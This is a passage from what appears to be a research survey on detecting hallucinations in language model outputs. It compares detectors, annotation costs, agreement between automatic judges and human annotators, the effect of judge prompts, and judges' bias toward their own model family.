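| Detector | Precision, alone | Recall, alone | F1, alone | F1 with first turn |
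|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (32 billion parameters) | 63.3 | 64.5 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 53.9 | 72.1 | 61.7 | 60.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 53.9 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 50.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 54.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 56.9 | 45.8 | 50.8 | 48.5 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 62.0 | 27.9 | 38.5 | 36.7 |

Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 47.8, and four of the six detectors score close to or below that. Combining several models by majority vote gave at most 62.7, slightly less than Qwen 3 alone. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models tend to make the same mistakes.

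Qwen 3's result is less discouraging when compared with human agreement. The F1 between two human annotators averaged 73.8, only about 10 points higher. With labels this uncertain, we can hardly expect a detector to score far above 73.8. The test also leaves out web search and larger models, which should help with the factual errors that make up most of the dataset.

Showing the models the first turn improved F1 only for Qwen 3, and by less than half a point. For Llama 3.1, it raised recall from 49% to 61% but lowered precision from 54% to 39%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the extra text may confuse the models. The possible benefit was also small, since only half of the answers came with an earlier turn and very few errors were contradictions. These results are a weak reason to hide earlier turns from a judge, particularly when a follow-up answer cannot be understood without them.

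### A detector for legal chats

HalluDetect was built for a narrower task, checking a chatbot that advises consumers in India about complaints. Anaokar and colleagues tested it on 115 chats between legal experts and the chatbot, averaging seven turns each.

Chatbot conversations contain many sentences that no document will support, such as offers of help and questions to the user. HalluDetect therefore collects suspicious statements first and then discards the harmless ones. For each turn, it summarises the conversation so far and retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot used. A language model lists statements that the documents contradict or do not support, then rates how serious each one is from 1 to 5. The system keeps those rated 4 or 5.

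In one chat, a user asked about consumer courts in the Indian state of Tripura. HalluDetect first listed three statements from the reply: the name and location of a state commission, two phone numbers, and an offer to answer more questions. None of them appeared in the retrieved documents. HalluDetect rated them 4, 5 and 1, so the final list included the commission and the phone numbers but not the offer.

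Dropping an offer of help is right under almost any definition of hallucination, because an offer makes no factual claim. But this filter could also remove a small factual error that gets a rating of 3. HalluDetect's rates therefore count only hallucinations that a language model judges serious, and are not comparable with rates that count every unsupported claim.

Anaokar and colleagues compared it with two detectors designed for single answers. HHEM 2.1 is based on entailment, and LettuceDetect marks unsupported words.

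| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 27.9% | 98.4% | 43.5% |
| LettuceDetect | 30.6% | 96.9% | 46.5% |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 54.6% | 80.6% | 65.1% |
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | 54.3% | 94.3% | 68.9% |

The older detectors find almost every error but also flag polite remarks and common-sense statements, so about 70% of their flags are wrong. HalluDetect reduces this to about 45%, so a reviewer still sees nearly one false alarm for every real error flagged.

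HalluDetect's reported recall may be too high. Anaokar and colleagues say in one place that annotators using HalluDetect made the reference labels, and in another that the legal experts who wrote the chats made them. If the annotators started from HalluDetect's output, they would have been more likely to overlook the errors it missed. One error HalluDetect missed was a false address for an airline's office in Bangalore. The address looked plausible but was not in the documents.

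Checking a chat took an average of 23 model calls and 69,402 tokens, about 2.5 times as many tokens as the chatbot used to hold the conversation. Anaokar and colleagues estimate the running time at 23 minutes per chat, which is probably too high because they assume a model processes input as slowly as it generates output. Even so, the method is better suited to reviewing finished chats than to stopping an error before the user sees it.

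### One label per turn or per conversation

A single label for a whole conversation doesn't show where the errors began, and when errors are common, almost every conversation gets the same label. A single label on a long answer has the same weaknesses to a lesser degree.

Labelling each turn separately avoids this, but it can count one mistake several times. If the Curie model gives the wrong death year, then the wrong age, then the wrong number of years since her death, three turns fail because of one mistake. All three failures matter to somebody deciding which answers to show a user, but the second and third add little for somebody counting what the model got wrong. An annotator could serve both purposes by labelling each claim and noting which earlier claim it depends on.

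In AuthenHallu, hallucinations cluster within conversations. Ren and colleagues found them in 251 of the 800 answers and 163 of the 400 two-answer conversations (40.8%). These totals imply that both answers were hallucinated in 88 conversations and only one was in 75. If hallucinations occurred independently at the same overall rate, both answers would be hallucinated in only about 39 conversations. An answer was hallucinated 70% of the time when the other answer in its conversation was, and 14% of the time when the other was not.

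As with the sentences in ANAH, this does not prove that one error caused another, because some of the 25 models were weaker than others and some subjects were harder. The rates were 60% for both mathematics and questions about dates.

The choice of unit can even change which system looks best. Anaokar and colleagues used HalluDetect to compare five versions of their chatbot, each in 30 simulated chats with a language model as the user. They calculated errors per turn in two ways, once over all the turns together and once for each chat before averaging:

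| Chatbot | Errors per turn, all turns together | Errors per turn, averaged over chats | Chats with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 0.82 | 0.79 | 60% |
| Stricter prompt | 0.77 | 0.89 | 63% |
| Second model edits the answer | 0.45 | 0.47 | 57% |
| Second model checks each fact | 0.59 | 0.59 | 50% |
| Several models with separate roles | 0.42 | 0.43 | 47% |

The stricter prompt looks slightly better than the basic version in the first column and worse in the other two. Editing the answer works better than checking each fact when results are measured per turn, but worse when they are measured per chat. The version with separate roles does best on every measure. It halves the errors per turn, but the number of chats with an error falls only from 18 to 14. With 30 chats per version and a detector whose flags are wrong almost half the time, differences of one or two chats could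 easily be due to chance.

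## What automatic annotation costs

Each claim normally needs its own evidence and its own verdict, so the cost of labelling grows with the length of the answer. For an answer with $n$ claims, the price is roughly

$$C=c_x+n\,(s\,p+c_v)$$

Here $c_x$ is the price of extracting the claims, $s$ is the number of searches per claim, $p$ is the price of one search, and $c_v$ is the price of the model calls that write queries, read the evidence and give a verdict.

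SAFE can make up to 13 calls to check each claim, according to *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Eight are model calls and five are searches. Two of the model calls reword the claim and check its relevance, five write search queries, and one gives the final verdict. The seven claims in the Curie answer could take 56 model calls and 35 searches, on top of the calls that split the answer.

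The largest cost depends on the design and the model. When Xie and colleagues ran SAFE on 559 ready-made claims, the searches cost $2.93. The model calls cost $6.34 with GPT-4o, so searches made up about a third of the total. With GPT-4o-mini, the model calls cost only $0.43, and searches made up 87% of the total.

If the user supplies a document, no search is needed, and most of the cost comes from having the model read the document. Checking 12 claims one at a time against a 2,500-token document requires the model to read 30,000 tokens of evidence, while checking all 12 in a single call requires only 2,500. Comparing sampled answers also avoids searches, but it can take hundreds of model calls for one biography.

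The price of checking an answer is the total for all the calls, but the delay depends on which calls have to wait for others. SAFE's five searches for a claim must run one after another, because each query depends on the earlier results, but different claims can be checked at the same time. Checking 12 claims in parallel costs the same as checking them in turn and could take a twelfth of the time.

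More reasoning can also increase running time much more than price. In the medical study by Huang and colleagues, 677 verdicts from GPT-5.4 cost $3.54 and took 35 minutes at the lowest reasoning setting. At the highest setting, they cost $5.66 and took 4 hours 45 minutes, with no improvement in recall. The price rose by only 60%, probably because every request also included ten passages to read. Some of the delay may have been waiting time, because the requests ran in batch mode, where the provider processes them in bulk.

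### A budget for 1,000 answers

Labelling 1,000 answers that contain 12 claims each means labelling 12,000 claims. A search costs about a tenth of a cent.

| Item | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches, five per claim | 60,000 | $0.001 | $60 |
| Searches, about three per answer | 3,000 | $0.001 | $3 |
| Verdicts from GPT-5.4 | 12,000 | $0.0054 | $65 |
| Checking by three people | 12,000 | $7.50 | $90,000 |

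Huang and colleagues paid $149.82 for 27,751 verdict requests in batch mode at low reasoning effort. That price excludes retrieval, which they ran on their own computers. Their best retriever took 27 hours on one GPU to find passages for the claims.

With five searches per claim, the automatic check costs about $125 plus extraction. Cutting the searches by 95% saves $57, a little under half, and almost all of the rest goes to verdicts. Extraction can be expensive too. Song and colleagues estimated in 2024 that SAFE's instructions for rewording claims and checking their relevance cost $1.70 per 100 claims, not counting the text being checked. At that rate, 12,000 claims would cost $204.

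Other tasks can be cheaper. PsiloQA's labels cost less than a cent per answer, and HalluHard's searches cost about a tenth of a cent per claim.

The price of human checking comes from Niwa and colleagues, whose three annotators each spent about three minutes on a claim. Using one annotator per claim would reduce the total to $30,000 and take 600 hours. Human checking is cheaper when the evidence is easy to find. Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography for checking against Wikipedia. At that rate, 1,000 answers would cost $4,000, still about 30 times as much as the automatic check.

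The cheap labels are less complete than the expensive ones, however. At the rate used here, GPT-5.4 found only 26% of the errors clinicians had confirmed.

### Extracting and checking in one call

Combining steps can save time. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, began by timing VeriScore. An average answer had 14 sentences and 23 claims, so it needed 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verdict calls. This took about 104 seconds, including 83 seconds for the language model calls.

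VeriFastScore, a replacement for VeriScore, searches once for each sentence in the answer and puts all the results into one prompt with the answer. A single model call then returns a list of labelled claims. The model is Llama 3.1 8B, trained on about 9,000 answers that VeriScore had labelled.

The average time fell to 23 seconds. The paper reports a 6.6-fold speedup, although these averages work out to about 4.5-fold. Search costs fell much less, from 1.7 to 1.1 cents per answer, because the system still searches for every sentence.

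To measure the loss of accuracy, Rajendhran and colleagues compared VeriFastScore's labels with VeriScore's. VeriFastScore gave 66% of VeriScore's claims the same label and 17.6% a different one, and it missed 15%. Some of these differences cancel out in averages, so the correlation between the two systems' scores rose from 0.80 for single answers to 0.94 for the average scores of 12 models. VeriFastScore is therefore better suited to ranking models than to marking individual claims.

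This comparison doesn't show which system is right when the two disagree. The first author therefore checked 401 claims from 21 answers and judged 8.5% of the labels wrong. About three-quarters of the wrong labels marked an unsupported claim as supported. VeriFastScore also missed claims in 29% of the answers, and in half of those it extracted claims only from the last few sentences.

Given three examples in its prompt but no training, GPT-4o missed 71% of the claims in the combined task. The test cost about $300.

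### Stopping the search early

FIRE saves searches by letting the model give a verdict as soon as it is confident. Xie and colleagues compared it with SAFE on 559 claims from three datasets. The last three columns give the false support rate, here the share of false claims that the system labelled true:

| System | Model calls | Searches | Hours | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
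| SAFE, GPT-4o-mini | $0.43 | $2.93 | 4.25 | 21% | 56% | 31% |
| FIRE, GPT-4o-mini | $0.14 | $0.20 | 1.25 | 41% | 56% | 33% |
| FIRE without search, GPT-4o-mini | $0.11 | – | 1.34 | 52% | 64% | 43% |
| SAFE, GPT-4o | $6.34 | $2.93 | 4.62 | 23% | 40% | 40% |
| FIRE, GPT-4o | $3.35 | $0.60 | 1.31 | 29% | 46% | 33% |

FIRE reportedly cuts model costs by a factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5, with slightly better accuracy. Those factors are averages over several older systems, all using GPT-4o-mini. Compared with SAFE alone, the factors are about 3 and 15.

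The accuracy claim also obscures that FIRE can miss more false claims than SAFE. With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE accepted about 23 of the 56 false claims in FacTool-QA, while SAFE accepted about 12. Xie and colleagues think this dataset contains rarer facts than the other two, so skipping searches would do the most harm there. Judging by the search costs, GPT-4o-mini searched about once for every three claims and GPT-4o about once per claim, although GPT-4o-mini is the weaker model and probably needed the evidence more.

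FIRE also shows that a faster run can cost more. When Xie and colleagues stopped GPT-4o-mini from writing out its reasoning, the running time fell from 1.25 hours to 0.54. But the model became less confident and searched about three times as often, so the total price rose from $0.34 to $0.66.

Some searches seem to be wasted. On a separate set of 631 claims, ending the search when queries or results became repetitive cut search costs by a third without lowering F1. Requiring at least one search nearly doubled search costs and did not improve F1. Small differences in these tests mean little, though, because 44 of the 135 errors that Xie and colleagues examined came from unclear claims or wrong labels in the datasets.

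Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) designed *FaStFact* to address slow checking and insufficient evidence. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), the system works in two stages, and for claims that remain after the first, it downloads full web pages instead of relying on snippets. It therefore puts more work into each difficult claim and less into the rest. Their test set, FaStFact-Bench, contains nearly 7,000 human-labelled claims from long answers, and includes biographies and questions written by experts.

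### Sharing evidence between claims

All seven claims in the Curie answer are about the same person, so one good page could settle most of them. Most annotators still search for each claim separately and often find the same pages again. EAVer, the system that Zheng and colleagues built, avoids this by handling the whole answer in one continuous exchange with a model:

1. The model lists the claims. It gives each one a confidence level (high, medium or low) and names its main subject.
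2. It groups claims with the same subject.
3. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it labels them all from memory.
4. Otherwise, it searches for the group as a whole and writes a one-line summary of what it found. It then labels every claim in the group.

The summaries stay in the prompt, so the model can use them for later groups. If only the Sorbonne claim in the Curie answer is in doubt, it might lead to one search about her career, compared with 35 searches for SAFE.

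Zheng and colleagues trained small open models to follow this procedure. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the training demonstrations using the correct claims and labels, and 1,447 of them passed automatic checks. The small models learned from these demonstrations but did not see the correct labels when tested.

They used two test sets whose labels mean different things. The first is a cleaned version of VeriFastScore's test data, with 22,532 claims. Its labels come from the VeriScore system, so a high score means agreement with another automatic annotator. The second is FaStFact-Bench, with labels from people. In the table, "FSR" is the false support rate. The older search systems used GPT-4.1, apart from VeriFastScore's trained model:

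| System | Searches per answer | VeriFastScore data: macro-F1 | VeriFastScore data: FSR | FaStFact-Bench: macro-F1 | FaStFact-Bench: FSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 63.4 | 64.0% | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 63.4 | 64.0% | 69.3 | 48.1% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.8 | 56.6% | 64.6 | 47.4% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 63.4 | 55.5% | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 70.6 | 38.3% | 65.0 | 36.3% |
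| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 73.4 | 41.6% | 74.1 | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 65.1 | 68.8% | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 0 | 61.3 | 74.2% | 70.7 | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 0 | 49.5 | 89.2% | 54.3 | 89.7% |

EAVer has the highest macro-F1 on both sets and uses about 80% fewer searches than VeriFastScore. At a tenth of a cent per search, that saves a little over one cent per answer. EAVer still accepts more than a third of the unsupported claims. The search counts leave out model calls, so they don't reflect the full price of any system.

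The first test set is a weak standard. VeriScore scores only 63.4 on labels from its own earlier run. The new run used a different language model and probably found different pages, which changed many of the labels. VeriFastScore and EAVer were trained on similar labels, which gives them an advantage. FIRE's scores on this set are also almost identical to SAFE's, even for claim extraction, so one of those rows may be a mistake.

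FaStFact-Bench is the better test, but the comparison still favours EAVer in some ways. Macro-F1 counts only claims whose wording matches a reference claim, so the systems are scored on somewhat different sets of claims. EAVer's prompt includes the approximate number of claims in the answer, a hint that would not normally be available. The comparison also omits FaStFact itself.

The strongest models do well without search. On FaStFact-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher in a single call than all five older search systems and came within two points of EAVer. But on the first set, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69% of the unsupported claims. One likely reason is that VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" whenever its search results don't confirm it, and a model can't predict from memory which claims those will be.

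A model's memory is also less reliable for some subjects. For instance, Sonnet 5 did much better on Niwa and colleagues' Japanese claims when it had web pages to read.

Zheng and colleagues also removed parts of EAVer one at a time and tested each version on FaStFact-Bench:

| Version | Searches per answer | Length in tokens | Macro-F1 | False support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.10 | 2,474 | 74.1 | 35.9% |
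| No grouping | 6.35 | 4,821 | 71.8 | 39.4% |
| No confidence rule | 7.65 | 4,058 | 72.2 | 36.1% |
| No reuse of summaries | 5.72 | 4,260 | 72.4 | 40.3% |

The confidence rule labels confident groups from memory. In this test, removing it nearly doubled the number of searches but barely changed the false support rate.

An optional second round of training lowered the false support rate further. Zheng and colleagues trained the model on pairs of transcripts that differed only in their labels, teaching it to prefer the correctly labelled one. For a version based on Qwen2.5-7B, the rate on the first test set fell from 38.5% to 34.2%, with no loss in macro-F1.

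### Smaller models

Using a cheaper model for each verdict also saves money. In 2024, Tang and colleagues estimated that MiniCheck cost about 400 times less than GPT-4, for almost the same score on LLM-AggreFact. That ratio is out of date because cheap general models have appeared since. With FIRE, model calls for 631 claims cost $0.19 with GPT-4o-mini and $145.66 with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The F1 scores for finding false claims were 0.67 and 0.69, respectively.

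Small open models can cost more than paid services. In the same test, Llama 3.1 8B on a rented GPU cost $3.95, about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, and its F1 was only 0.57.

Renting a GPU can cost less than paying for GPT-5.4 if the GPU is kept busy. Huang and colleagues used the 24-billion-parameter model Mistral Small 3 to judge 27,751 claims, each with evidence from four retrievers in turn. One GPU produced these roughly 111,000 verdicts in 24 hours. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, that would cost $48, compared with about $600 at the rate they paid for GPT-5.4.

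Mistral Small 3 also found 35% of the clinicians' errors and GPT-5.4 found 26%, though the difference was not statistically significant. Gemma 3, a model of similar size to Mistral Small 3, found 8%. Size is a poor guide to how many errors a model will find, so a small model needs testing on labelled examples from the intended subject.

### Checking a sample

Estimating how often a model makes unsupported claims doesn't require checking every claim. If about 20% of claims are unsupported, a random sample of 1,000 gives the rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, at 95% confidence. At $7.50 per claim, human labels for this sample would cost $7,500, instead of $90,000 for all the claims.

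The sample should be spread over many answers, because errors tend to cluster. If $m$ is the number of claims checked in each answer and $\rho$ is the correlation between labels within an answer, the margin of error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Assuming, for illustration, a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same answer, checking all 12 claims in each of 83 answers gives a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Checking one claim in each of 1,000 answers takes about the same number of checks and gives a margin of 2.5 points. However, the system still has to extract all the claims from each answer before it can sample one fairly.

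Sampling is much less useful for deciding which answers to trust. If an answer has one unsupported claim among 12 and the annotator checks five at random, it will miss the error 58% of the time.

### Passing on the doubtful cases

An annotator can also use a cheap model to label the easy claims and send the rest to a larger model or a person. The average price per claim is then $c_1+e\,c_2$, where $c_1$ is the price of the first check, $e$ the share of claims passed on, and $c_2$ the price of the second check. In the budget above, the automatic check costs $125, while sending 10% of the claims to one person at $2.50 each would add $3,000, so the total depends much more on the share passed on than on the price of the first model.

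In GauntletScore's test, the general language model still had to process about 80% of the claims, because the two decision models were confident enough to settle only about 20%.

A model's stated confidence can also be a poor guide to which labels a person should check. On the first test set, EAVer correctly labelled about 85% of its high-confidence claims, 67% of its medium-confidence ones and 80% of its low-confidence ones. A person who reviewed only the low-confidence claims would miss the medium-confidence group, which had the highest error rate, as well as the roughly 15% of high-confidence labels that were wrong. Zheng and colleagues suggest that claims about familiar subjects lead to broad searches, whose results are easy to misread. For example, pages about Einstein mention both the 1921 Nobel Prize and its presentation in 1922.

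ElementCheck, from Wang and colleagues, uses a sentence's structure instead of the model's confidence to decide how to check it. It draws a graph of the people, places and other things the sentence links. If the graph is connected and compact, a model checks the sentence whole. Otherwise, the model checks each link and searches again only for the parts it could not settle. Wang and colleagues report a good balance of accuracy and cost. But a short sentence like "She died in 1935" has a very simple graph even if the person is obscure, so this rule is better at finding complicated sentences than doubtful facts.

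## How automatic labels compare with human judgement

Passing doubtful claims to a person improves the labels only if that person is more accurate than the model. People also supply the reference labels in most tests of automatic annotators, so their mistakes can make an annotator seem better or worse than it is.

### How far people agree

Agreement between people varies widely with the task. Two students gave the same verdict on 92.5% of the cited content in HalluHard, but kappa was only 0.59 for whole answers in AuthenHallu. In PsiloQA, the spans two people marked overlapped by 77%.

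Borderline cases cause much of the disagreement. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled 750 summaries written by ten language models. Besides "consistent" and "unwanted", they could choose "benign" for an addition that the source lacks but a reader would accept, and "questionable" for content that readers might reasonably judge differently. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha on the same scale as kappa, was 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones, but 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate class. The annotators had already raised these figures by discussing their labels. When they worked alone in the first round, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

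Researchers often treat agreement between people as a ceiling for automatic annotators, but it is not a strict limit. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, two people independently labelled 300 answers and agreed on 271 of them (90.3%, with a kappa of 0.81). Suppose that each person is right with probability $q$ and that their mistakes are independent. They then agree with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2$$

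which equals 0.903 when $q$ is about 0.95. A perfect annotator would therefore match either person on about 95% of the answers, more often than the two people match each other. An annotator that did much better than 95% would have to be repeating that person's mistakes. In practice, people tend to go wrong on the same difficult answers, so their true accuracy is probably lower than this calculation suggests.

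Many papers give readers no way to judge how good their human labels are. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Of these, 27 gave no figure for agreement, and only 22 described any quality checks, such as a pilot study or training for the annotators. Only eight included all ten of the basic details that the review checked for, such as the definition of hallucination and the instructions to annotators.

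The reviewers classed agreement as high in 20 of the 37 evaluations that reported a figure, medium in 15 and low in two. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that researchers who found poor agreement may have chosen not to report it. If so, the published figures overstate how consistent human labels are.

### What people miss

Agreement figures can't show what both annotators overlooked. In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) looked for such omissions while testing a system that checks the claims in scientific papers. FactReview compares claims with the literature, works through derivations and, where possible, runs the paper's code.

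Ten master's and PhD students read 36 papers, with three students assigned to each paper. They listed the claims that could be checked and labelled them before seeing any output from FactReview. The researchers pooled the students' claims with FactReview's, and adjudicators removed duplicates and invalid entries without knowing who had found each claim. On average, a student found 68.3% of the claims in the final list, and FactReview found 88.1%.

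Neither figure is true recall, because the list leaves out any claim that everyone missed. The comparison is also between the system and a single student, and the three students who read each paper would have found more together. Even so, one reader of a long technical text can evidently miss many checkable statements, so one person's list is a poor standard for judging an extractor.

Students and FactReview gave the same label to only 61.5% of the claims that both found. Most of the disagreement seems to come from claims that the students labelled "unverified". These made up 53.6% of the students' claims, and FactReview reached a verdict on about 69% of them. If the shared claims are typical, these verdicts account for about 37 of the 38.5 percentage points of disagreement, and outright conflicts were rare.

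People also miss errors in short texts. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, rechecked two collections of news summaries with human labels. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled every summary. Two of the researchers then examined 141 cases in which the two models and the original label did not all agree. In 84 of these, the models agreed with each other and the original label was the odd one out:

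| Original human label | Label from both models | Cases | Researchers sided with the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Hallucinated | 44 | 43 |
| Hallucinated | Consistent | 40 | 27 |

The original annotators seem to have wrongly passed some summaries and wrongly flagged others. The models were nearly always right when they flagged a summary that the annotators had passed, but less reliable when they passed one that the annotators had flagged.

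The procedure favoured the models because the researchers could read the models' explanations but had only a label from the original annotators. They also did not recheck the summaries on which everyone agreed. On the smaller collection, the corrections raised Gemini's accuracy from 87.7% to 96.2% without any change to its answers.

### SAFE and the crowd workers

The best-known claim that an automatic annotator has outperformed people concerns SAFE. The first version of the SAFE paper called the system's performance "superhuman". Jerry Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on about 16,000 claims from FActScore's biographies, which people had already labelled. SAFE agreed with the human labels on 72% of the claims. The researchers then checked a random sample of 100 disagreements themselves, with full access to the internet. They judged SAFE right in 76 cases, the human annotators right in 19 and neither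 right in five. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the human labels.

If SAFE and the human annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE labelled about 93% of the claims correctly and the annotators about 77%. Both figures are probably too high, because the audit did not check the labels they agreed on, and some of those must be wrong.

The main objection is that the human annotators had a different task. The annotators, freelancers hired online, checked each claim against Wikipedia, while SAFE used Google and the audit used the whole internet. Suppose a biography correctly names an actor's school, but Wikipedia doesn't mention it. An annotator who followed the instructions would label the claim unsupported. SAFE might find the school in a newspaper article, and the audit would then count the annotator's label as wrong.

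The annotators' agreement with each other supports this objection. When two of them labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on which model wrote it. Careless annotators would have disagreed with each other about as often as they disagreed with SAFE, so the different evidence probably explains much of the gap.

The audit shows that SAFE is better than freelancers who consult Wikipedia at judging whether a biographical claim is true, at about a twentieth of the price, but it does not show how SAFE compares with specialists or with people who can use the same search engine. The study by Zhao and colleagues, in which SAFE agreed 84% of the time with people who had full internet access, comes closer to that comparison.

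### How the judge's instructions change the result

SAFE and the freelancers applied different standards because they had different evidence. Valjakka and colleagues show that a judge's prompt can also lead it to apply the wrong standard. They collected answers to 300 questions from each of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, for a total of 900 answers. The questions covered trivia, problems that require combining several facts, and common misconceptions, and each came with a short reference answer.

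One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, using the web where the reference was not enough, and found false content in 401. Seven judges then labelled the same answers twice, prompted once to check faithfulness to the reference and once to check factual correctness.

In the table, each kappa range covers the three models that wrote the answers. The other columns give false alarm rates on the 499 correct answers and false support rates on the 401 false ones. The last row is an entailment model, which has no prompt to change and uses the usual threshold of 0.5.

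| Labeller | Faithfulness: kappa | False alarms | False support | Factual: kappa | False alarms | False support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 76% | 1% | 0.62–0.78 | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 51% | 4% | 0.63–0.77 | 12% | 16% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39–0.59 | 34% | 12% | 0.60–0.69 | 13% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 17% | 11% | 0.71–0.76 | 11% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38–0.57 | 36% | 15% | 0.50–0.62 | 10% | 34% |
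| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21–0.38 | 56% | 12% | 0.43–0.61 | 19% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23–0.37 | 43% | 27% | 0.22–0.47 | 5% | 65% |
| Entailment model | 0.03–0.05 | 94% | 1% | – | – | – |

The entailment model did little better than flagging everything. Over 98% of its errors were false alarms, because a reference of a few words rarely entails a full sentence. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 raised kappa to between 0.22 and 0.40, but finding that threshold required the human labels.

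With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 was almost as strict, flagging three-quarters of the correct answers. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 17% of them, so it seems to have applied the same instructions much more loosely. This looseness improved its agreement with the human labels, which measured factual correctness, but it could be a fault in a judge that checks contract summaries for faithfulness. With the factual prompt, the two models performed about equally well.

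The factual prompt also contains a decision procedure, which might have helped regardless of how the prompt defines an error. To separate the two effects, the researchers tested GPT-5-mini with a short and a structured version of each prompt. For the faithfulness prompt, kappa was 0.41 with the short version and 0.31 with the structured one. For the factual prompt, it was 0.71 and 0.74. The definition of an error therefore mattered far more than the structure.

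The researchers also tested the effect of elaborations, meaning details beyond the basic answer. Removing these from answers labelled with the faithfulness prompt reduced the false alarm rate from 52.9% to 23.2%, with 45 false alarms disappearing and four new ones appearing. Elaborations therefore caused more than half of the false alarms.

Changing the definition did not help every judge. Llama 3 8B passed 65% of the false answers with the factual prompt, although it had applied the same rules correctly to six simple examples. The prompt supplies no evidence about added details, so a judge can recognise false ones only from what it learned in training. Small models retain fewer facts, which may be why all three passed so many false answers.

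These results are only a limited guide to long answers, because the study capped answers at 96 or 128 tokens, depending on the model. The cap cut off 258 answers mid-text. Even within this range, agreement fell as answers got longer. With the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the human labels on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

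On complete answers, these judges had a kappa of 0.79 to 0.81, close to the second person's 0.83. On the cut-off answers, their kappa was 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.75 for the second person. The judges seem to fall further behind people on longer text, but 192 of the 258 cut-off answers came from the questions about misconceptions, which may be harder to judge for other reasons. Each answer also got a single label, so a longer answer gave the judge and the person more details to disagree about.

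### Summaries chosen to be difficult

FaithBench reports much worse results for automatic labelling. The best system Bao and colleagues tested was RAGAS, which splits a summary into claims and checks them with GPT-4o. Its balanced accuracy was 62.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Most of the other systems scored below 60%.

How the summaries were chosen explains part of this. The researchers ran five popular detectors on existing summaries and kept source passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries, because they thought specialists' time was better spent on hard cases than on obvious ones.

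This kind of selection lowers scores even for good detectors. Suppose two detectors are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. They will disagree on 18% of summaries, and exactly one of them will be right each time. On a test of only these summaries, each would score about 50%. FaithBench's selection is less extreme, but the detectors used for it scored only 51% to 56% when they judged whole summaries.

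*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared FaithBench with three less selective collections of summaries. With the FACTS Grounding prompt, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 76% to 83% on the other three and 66% on FaithBench. The best judge given no examples, o3-mini at a high reasoning setting, reached 68.8%.

The increase from 62.3% to 68.8% is partly due to the later study using an easier version of the test. That study left out summaries that were only benign or questionable, and it combined the annotators' labels differently. GPT-4o scored 56.2% in the first study and 62.5% in the second with nearly the same simple prompt.

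Giving the judge human-labelled examples helped more. Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, which shows the judge nine other summaries of the same article with the errors people marked in them. This raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy to 84.0%. With these examples, o3-mini still passed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted content (19%) and flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones (13%). FaithJudge suits leaderboards, where many models summarise the same articles, but it cannot help with a new article until people have labelled several summaries of it.

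Random samples of ordinary summaries are easier for judges. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of human faithfulness labels, an annotator checked 492 sentences from 100 summaries, 25 from each of four benchmarks, without seeing earlier labels. Qwen3-32B disagreed with this annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, while Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on as many as 29% on one benchmark. Checking one sentence at a time is also easier than judging a whole summary, so the selection of summaries explains only part of the difference from FaithBench.

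### Preference for a judge's own family

An automatic annotator might also favour text by its own model or by others from the same company. In FACTS Grounding, models rated their own answers slightly higher than those of other models, and newer studies have found the same tendency in other tasks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions. Every judge, even those whose answers were among the weakest, ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. Knowing which model had written an answer did not explain this bias.

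The preference can extend to a whole family of models. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored conversations in which models handled customer complaints. Each judge favoured its own family most. The effect was largest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much smaller for GPT-5.

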